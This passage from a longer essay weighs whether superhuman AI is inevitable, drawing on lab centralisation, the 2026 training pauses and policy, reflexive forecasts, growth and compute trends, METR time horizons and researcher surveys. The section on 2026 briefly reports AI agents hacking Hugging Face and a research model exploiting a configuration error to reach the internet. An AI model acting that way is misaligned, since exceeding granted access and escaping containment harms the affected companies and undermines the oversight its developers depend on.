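In his most original argument, Borretti asks how something as centralised as frontier AI development can be inevitable. He says there are in effect two frontier AI companies, both in the same city, and that they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance AI slightly. The few researchers who can do the work keep moving between companies. Only two countries, the United States and China, are competing. Nuclear weapons once looked much harder to contain, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even North Korea built them.

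The more groups that can build superhuman AI, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. Suppose each group has a 90% chance of holding back for the next decade, and the groups decide independently. The chance that all of them hold back is then 81% (0.9²) for two groups, 35% for ten, and about 0.5% for fifty. In reality the decisions are not independent, because a law can stop several companies at once, and a company that goes ahead can lead the others to follow.

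The obvious reply to Borretti is that others will join the two groups, because costs fall and methods spread. If the cost of reaching a given level of AI halved every two years, a $100 billion project would cost about $3 billion after ten years and about $100 million after twenty. That rate is made up, but any steady decline would eventually have the same effect. Borretti himself says that the leading companies adopted the same techniques in the same years. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the two leaders stopped, others might catch up within a year or so, though perhaps more slowly if they had been copying the leaders.

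This reply is stronger against the hope of preventing superhuman AI for a century than for ten years. Governments have an opportunity to prevent it while development is so expensive, but that opportunity shrinks as costs fall. They could prolong it by restricting the production and sale of AI chips, one of the measures Grace suggests.

### Who gains from talk of inevitability

The people who call superhuman AI inevitable often have money or power at stake. O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer at University College Cork, calls this the "manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). He argues that executives describe technology as a natural force when it results from particular decisions and investments. He thinks that when they say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". In his view, once the public accepts that AGI is coming,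 it stops asking whether anyone should build it. The companies can then present themselves as humanity's guardians, which helps them attract capital and avoid regulation.

He may be right about the motives, but a claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive. A geologist who owns shares in an oil company may still have found oil. Her shares are a reason to trust her word less and to look for evidence that other people can check.

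O'Sullivan does offer some evidence of that kind. Researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the middle of the twentieth century, and the predicted date has kept moving back. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't show that human-level AI will never arrive. He also says predicting AGI helps bring it about. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. If so, talk of inevitability makes superhuman AI more likely, whatever the speakers' motives.

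### What companies and governments did in 2026

In 2026 some of these executives began asking for a slowdown. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs then signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall. Amodei made the same appeal in a September essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday, even if it meant less growth.

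Two companies also stopped some of their training. One was OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company used the pause to strengthen its defences and resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

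Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January.

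Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned the delay in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

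The pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop briefly despite competition. But the delays were only 11 days and six weeks, compared with decades in Grace's cases, and neither company has proposed leaving superhuman AI unbuilt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He does not say the same about whether it arrives, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would still allow superhuman AI.

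In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants much more than this. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international agreement.

Alexandr Wang of Meta came closest to rejecting inevitability outright. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that in his post of 22 November he called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy" thinking. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Common Dreams quotes a reply from the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian,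 who pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Wang may have motives of his own, since Meta is apparently not one of Borretti's two frontier companies and a company behind the leaders can gain if everyone slows down.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. Two days after the executives' appeal in September, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that America stays ahead. In November he said that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI.

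His administration has, however, agreed on a voluntary accord with the leading companies. Officials met them on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines of the end of the year for an external auditor and the end of January for minimum standards for internal controls. None of the listed commitments limits the pace of development. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Sanders is urging the incoming Democratic majority to act. American policy could therefore change, but at the end of 2026 any limits on the pace of development were ones the companies had set for themselves.

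### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast that people will build superhuman AI can affect whether it comes true, because the people who might build, fund or ban the technology can read the forecast first.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in 1965, and chip companies came to use it as a schedule. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps with targets for years ahead, so that the suppliers of machines, materials and design software could be ready at the same time. A company that expected its rivals to meet the targets had to spend enough to meet them too. But physics also had to allow smaller transistors, and progress slowed as they became harder to make.

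Forecasts of superhuman AI could work the same way. Suppose investors stay away if the published chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is below 30%, and the real chance is then 10%. If the published chance is 30% or more, they invest, and the real chance rises to 70%. Published forecasts of 10% and 70% would both be correct, and knowing more about chips and algorithms would not help a forecaster choose between them.

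A forecast can also be self-defeating. Suppose publishing a high probability of superhuman AI would alarm governments into cutting the actual probability to 10%, while publishing a low one would leave it at 70%. No published figure would then be accurate. Investors and governments respond more gradually than this, and to many things besides forecasts, but both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts are plausible for AI.

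In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this reflexivity among the limitations of current forecasting. They also note that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little from that about whether a given action would change the chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies. Many quantitative models instead assume that nobody interrupts progress.

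Suppose the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is 70% without an international agreement to stop and 10% with one, and the chance of an agreement is 20%. The overall chance is then 58%. Raising the chance of an agreement to 50% would lower the overall chance to 40%. Someone who knew only the 58% figure couldn't work this out, and might conclude that superhuman AI will probably come whatever anyone does.

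## What long-run trends in growth, computing and AI capability show

Forecasts of superhuman AI usually start from a trend. World output has grown faster and faster over ten thousand years, computing has become cheaper for more than a century, and AI systems have completed increasingly long tasks since 2019. Extending one of these trends can give an arrival date, but only if the trend continues and what it measures leads to superhuman AI.

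### World output over millennia

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided the last two million years of economic history into periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes. Within a mode, world output doubles at a fixed interval. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried several versions, and in a revision from 2000 he prefers one with three modes:

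| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

Output doubled roughly 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and it doubles roughly 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

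Two jumps are few to extrapolate from, though Hanson gets a third by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode. His method is also poor at dating the next jump. If the industrial mode brought only as much growth as hunting or farming did, its successor should have appeared in 1976 or 1996, while another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. When he refitted his preferred version using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. A version with four modes predicted 35-fold. In the abstract of a later draft, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

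Growth since then has been slower than his preferred version implies. Under that version, growth in 2020, halfway through the changeover, should have been about 5.5% a year, midway between the farming and industrial rates. In the comments on *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Vinding puts average growth from 2015 to 2022 at 2.65%, though the pandemic lowered that average.

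Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate modes with a single equation. Without its random part and a small term for depreciation, it is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is world output, t is time, and s and B are constants that he estimates from the data. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the economy grows at the same percentage rate forever. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows at a higher percentage rate.

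The economic reason for a positive B is that people can share an idea without using it up. Roodman illustrates this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

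Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.47, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take 13.6 years, 9.3 years, 6.3 years and so on. This is a geometric series, and even with infinitely many terms it adds up to only about 63 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and output becomes infinite at the end of it. The exact solution is

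y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is output at the start. The expression in brackets shrinks to zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), and at that moment y is infinite.

Roodman added random shocks to his growth model to represent events such as the Black Death, partly in the hope that infinite output would become possible rather than inevitable, but it remained almost inevitable in the model. Starting from output in 2019, his preferred fit gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that this never happens.

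The model's near-certainty is unwarranted because the figure assumes that the equation is correct, and the equation must fail at some point, since infinite output is physically impossible. Using other selections of the same output series moves the median date to anywhere between 2041 and 2073, and fitting the equation to population instead gives 2175. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might spike or collapse. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, the model projects a crash instead of an explosion.

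In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to world population, and it predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date, but the curve did fit the past data. Population growth then peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

### Why the slowdown matters

World output has also departed from the equation. By Roodman's figures, the economy grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019. It was almost nine times as large in 2019 as in 1960, which, with B at 0.55, should have more than tripled the growth rate. For an economy the size of 2019's, his fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year before random shocks, but actual growth that year was 2.9%.

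Roodman reports this problem himself. He refitted the model repeatedly, each time using only the data before a given year, and compared its predictions with what followed. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, and since 1990 it has been lower than predicted every time. Random shocks would scatter the errors, so long runs of errors in the same direction suggest that the model leaves out something important. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and says this one may be a pause of a century or so. That is possible, but the pause would have to end soon for a forecast of 2047 to be right.

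The data for ancient times are also weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examined economist Michael Kremer's widely used population estimates. As far as he could tell, those for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found almost nothing to show that the Industrial Revolution continued a long acceleration, and thinks a one-off jump fits the data at least as well. A commenter who replied in detail accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show any acceleration, but still prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of jumps and because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better. The evidence doesn't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly, so forecasts that extend a smooth acceleration rest on an uncertain assumption.

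Economists have an explanation for the slowdown. Open Philanthropy argues that for most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After about 1880, richer families had fewer children, which broke this feedback loop. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, adds in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible models of this kind predict that growth will speed up if more output ever leads to more people again.

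AI could take the place of the extra people. If machines could do the work of human researchers, a richer economy could build more of them, and they would produce more ideas. This assumes that such machines already exist, so the growth record is some evidence about what might happen after people build superhuman AI, but hardly any evidence about when they will build it.

Vinding doubts that growth would explode even then. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* he quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who notes that Intel has long used its own chips to design better ones, yet its growth slowed. Vinding argues that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. If he is right, AI could surpass people at cognitive work without changing the growth rate much, and slow growth would be poor evidence that superhuman AI is far away.

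### Moore's law and Kurzweil's extension of it

Moore's law is more directly relevant, since AI runs on computers. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. That is about 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. Chip companies used the forecast as a schedule, as the last section described, which helps explain why growth has been so steady.

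A computer's usefulness depends on more than its transistor count, and some of the other factors have stopped keeping pace. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding cites the end of Moore's law and the slowing growth of supercomputers. He notes elsewhere that the cost of disk storage and the energy efficiency of chips have also been improving more slowly.

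The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought computing would keep improving even as individual technologies reached their limits. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) tracked the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars could buy from about 1900 onward. Five successive technologies kept that number rising: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and each time another took over. Kurzweil therefore expected a sixth technology to replace the flat silicon chip. He went on to forecast human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a "singularity", a period of change so fast that it transforms human life.

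Kurzweil's generalisation of Moore's law has done better than a simple forecast that the law would end and computing would stall. When single processors stopped getting much faster, engineers turned to graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and happen to suit neural networks. But Kurzweil's pattern rests on only five technologies, which he picked in hindsight, and it doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready each time.

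Hanson reports that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a desktop computer to match the raw computing power of a human brain around the mid-2020s. But even a computer that powerful cannot think without a suitable program. This objection was strong in 2001. It is weaker now because researchers have found that neural networks improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues count these "scaling laws", along with trends in computing and investment, among the forecasting inputs that have predictive value.

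Moore's law accounts for only a small part of the recent growth in computing power used to train AI. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the doubling every two years in Moore's law gives only about 1.4-fold a year. Much of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, so whether the trend continues depends on whether they can keep raising their budgets.

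### Measuring AI capability directly

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, skips the inputs and measures what the systems can do. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR gets skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

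p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the AI works for 16 hours. It may finish in minutes, or fail in minutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into one number. Epoch gives each system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the results people have observed, using the formula

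expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method lets Epoch compare systems that never took the same tests, provided that other systems' scores link those tests. The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch set GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale set the boiling point of water at 100. No point on Epoch's scale marks the human level.

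| System | Date | METR's 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction two months later lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its index rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The later rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about as fast.

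Both measures show that progress accelerated around 2024, but they aren't fully independent. They test many of the same systems, and both rely heavily on tasks that are easy to score, which are also the tasks that developers find easiest to train for.

### From two working days to a month

The time horizon is easier to extrapolate than the index because it is measured in a meaningful unit, hours of work. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that would take about 10 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, which gives 13 to 14 months. At the longer-run rate of 196 days, it would take 22 months. Counting from METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, these rates would put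 the first AI system with a one-month horizon between January 2027 and January 2028.

The starting point is uncertain, though. METR reported 16 hours as a lower bound, with a wide interval around it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. If the true horizon was 32 hours, one doubling has already happened and the date comes three to six months sooner, while a true horizon of 8 hours would delay it by the same amount.

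A 50% horizon also means that the system fails half the tasks of that length. An employer who wanted a month's work done would probably ask for better odds. In its first study, in 2025, METR found that horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, reaching a month at 80% takes another 2.3 doublings:

| Time per doubling | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
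|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 13–14 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 37 months |

Even the slowest of these dates is within a few years, so the choice of doubling time and success rate matters less than how far a one-month horizon in software is from superhuman AI. Software, like mathematics, suits AI because a computer can check the results. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and mostly don't involve other people. A month of a manager's or a nurse's work is different, and so is a month of research in which someone has to decide what is worth studying. Superhuman AI has to match people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and no time horizon on software tasks corresponds to that. Anyone who extends this line to the arrival of superhuman AI therefore has to choose the finishing point by judgement. Models that calculate an arrival date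 depend on the same judgement, along with several others.

### How far the lines can go

Every exponential trend in a physical quantity ends, and some of the current ones can't continue for long. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). If their spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would exceed the world's entire current output by 2035. Electricity imposes a similar limit. The largest AI data center in operation has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts (Epoch AI, September 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). If that capacity doubled twelve times, it would exceed the world's average electricity supply.

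These limits are years away, and growth in inputs will probably slow well before reaching them. Progress could continue if better algorithms or more efficient chips made up the difference, which is physically possible. A commenter on *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* disputes Vinding's claim that computing is nearing its limits, estimating that even conventional computing could become about 100,000 times as energy-efficient as it is now. Vinding answers that a new kind of hardware might achieve this, but that recent trends give little reason to expect one soon. Budgets and power supplies are therefore strong reasons to doubt that today's pace will last for decades, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it will last another two years.

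AI progress also becomes harder to measure as systems improve. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best system solved about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch declared the test saturated. This is evidence of very fast progress in mathematics, but a saturated test can't measure further progress. METR has the same difficulty with tasks longer than 16 hours, so its trend has become hardest to measure at the time when forecasters rely on it most.

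A more basic problem is that the same data can fit both a trend that continues and one that levels off. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first. Suppose that METR's time horizon were heading for a ceiling of 160 hours, just short of a working month. At 16 hours, a standard S-curve would be only 10% below the exponential it first resembled, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. The record up to March 2026 therefore fits both a trend that passes a month in 2027 and one that never gets there. Vaclav Smil, who has studied growth in everything from crops to megacities, argues in his book *Growth* that people can tell only in hindsight which kind of curve they were on, according to a review in The New Atlantis. Physics World reports his complaint that forecasters often mistake a technology's early improvements for the start of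 an exponential.

A trend can continue without leading to superintelligence. Borretti argues that any trends cited as evidence that humanity is destined to build superintelligence would equally support futures in which people enhance their bodies or upload their minds. Cheaper computing and better knowledge of the brain would help with all of these. His objection works well against long historical trends like Kurzweil's, but less well against METR's, which tracks AI systems themselves and has little to do with brain implants.

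The best reply to this caution is that people have repeatedly announced a plateau and been wrong. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced AI, but Epoch's index shows no slowdown over the following year. In August 2025, after a disappointing launch of GPT-5, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* About seven months later, METR measured a time horizon more than four times as long as GPT-5's.

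This record is a good reason to doubt the next announcement that progress is about to stop. But the 2024 reports were partly right, because the gains from training larger models on more text had become harder to get. Developers kept up the pace by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems step by step. Kurzweil described this pattern, in which one method levels off and another replaces it. The trend continued because researchers found a new method in time, and they may not manage that every time.

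A crude rule can estimate how likely a trend is to continue. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in 1993 that if all you know about something is that it has lasted T years, the chance that it will last at least x more is T/(T + x). METR's trend had lasted about seven years by 2026. By this rule, it has a 79% chance of lasting another 22 months, long enough to reach a working month at the slowest of the three rates. It has a 41% chance of lasting another ten years and a 19% chance of lasting another thirty. A forecaster who also knows about budgets, power supplies and new training methods should adjust these figures, perhaps by a lot, but only strong evidence from outside the trend would justify raising any of them to near-certainty.

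## Surveys of AI researchers

Turning a trend into an arrival date takes judgement, and surveys combine the judgements of many AI researchers into one date. AI Impacts has run the longest series, with four surveys since 2016. In the latest, researchers gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. On a separate question about every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance was 2098.

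### How three answers become a date

For its latest survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It assigns two forms of question at random. Some people estimate the years when the chance of an event will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. Others estimate the chance that the event will happen within 10 years, within 20 years and by a third, later date, which it calls the fixed-years framing.

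Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. To turn these into a headline date, the analyst fits a curve to each person's three points, then combines everyone's curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) describes these steps in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and notes that both require judgement.

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers:

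F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k)·θᵏ)) · ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the chance that the event happens within t years of the survey. The number k sets the curve's shape, θ sets how far it stretches over time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer finds the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. If someone gives 10% for 5 years ahead, 50% for 30 years and 90% for 100 years, the best fit has k close to 1, meaning a steady chance of about 2.3% a year. If k is above 1, the yearly chance starts near zero and rises.

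AI Impacts then averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probability for 2030, then for 2031, and so on. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

Averaging people's probability curves gives a different result from averaging their dates. If three people each expect a constant yearly chance of superhuman AI arriving, with even odds after 10, 30 and 200 years respectively, their average curve reaches 50% after about 31 years. That is close to the middle person's answer, while the average of their three dates is 80 years. One extreme sceptic therefore can't move the combined 50% date far into the future.

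However, extreme respondents strongly influence the two ends of the curve. In this example the average reaches 10% after about three and a half years, mostly because of the first person, and 90% after almost 350 years, almost entirely because of the third. In 2023 AI Impacts reported a 10% chance by 2027 that machines would outperform people at every task. A minority who expected this very soon could have produced that figure, even if a typical researcher thought it less likely.

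### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used a simpler method for a poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked every respondent to name years, and reported the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" might have put off some respondents or linked the poll to a particular camp.

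Respondents had to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and say by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists. For each probability, they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Müller and Bostrom invited four groups:

| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance |
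|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 |

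The overall date of 2040 is at least eight years earlier than the dates from three of the four groups. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 42% of the answers, and they were the most committed to general intelligence as the field's goal. A poll with equal numbers from each group would probably have given a date nearer 2050.

HLMI in this sense is well short of superhuman AI, since a machine could qualify by matching a typical human in most professions. So Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon afterwards a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. The groups disagreed much more on this question, with a thirty-year median of 90% among participants from the conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the most-cited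 authors.

Müller and Bostrom say that their survey aimed to find out what experts think, not to produce well-founded predictions, and that readers should treat the results with some caution. They also mention an old complaint that such forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years from whenever the question is asked.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has surveyed far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises that survey's forecasts and method.

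| Survey | Respondents | Share of those invited who replied | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to be able to do every task in 45 years. By the end of 2024, the estimate was about 18 years. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the expected date moved 12 or 13 years earlier, depending on how AI Impacts analysed the 2022 answers. The most likely explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. But AI Impacts also invited researchers from six venues in 2023, up from two conferences, so the difference may partly reflect who was invited.

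AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, before respondents had seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra, and published them 21 months later. The 2042 date therefore reflects what published researchers thought two years ago. They may well give an earlier date now, since the date moved five years closer in the little over a year between the third and fourth surveys. AI Impacts has published no newer answers to the same question. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answered in spring 2026, but its members were chosen differently and answered different questions.

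Müller and Bostrom's survey and the latest AI Impacts survey give similar dates for HLMI, 2040 and 2042, but define the term very differently. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI had to match a typical human in most professions, whereas AI Impacts' has to beat human workers at every task and cost less. Researchers in 2024 gave about the same date for a much harder achievement, which suggests that they expected much faster progress than researchers had twelve years earlier.

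### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which people could build machines to do the work of every occupation, with better results and at lower cost than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to ignore jobs or tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

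An occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, reads scans, operates and talks to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it is inconsistent to think HLMI more likely than FAOL by any given year.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, a difference of 69 years. They gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual researcher was inconsistent. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and with samples of this size the two groups should have had much the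 same opinions, so the gap comes mainly from the difference between the questions.

AI Impacts defined FAOL by whether machines *could be built* for any occupation, and told respondents to leave adoption aside. Sarma and colleagues say FAOL has a later date than HLMI because it requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain the gap but doesn't match that definition. They also describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, omitting the requirement that the machines be cheaper. A machine that did a cleaner's work perfectly for $1,000 an hour would meet their description but not the definition used in the survey.

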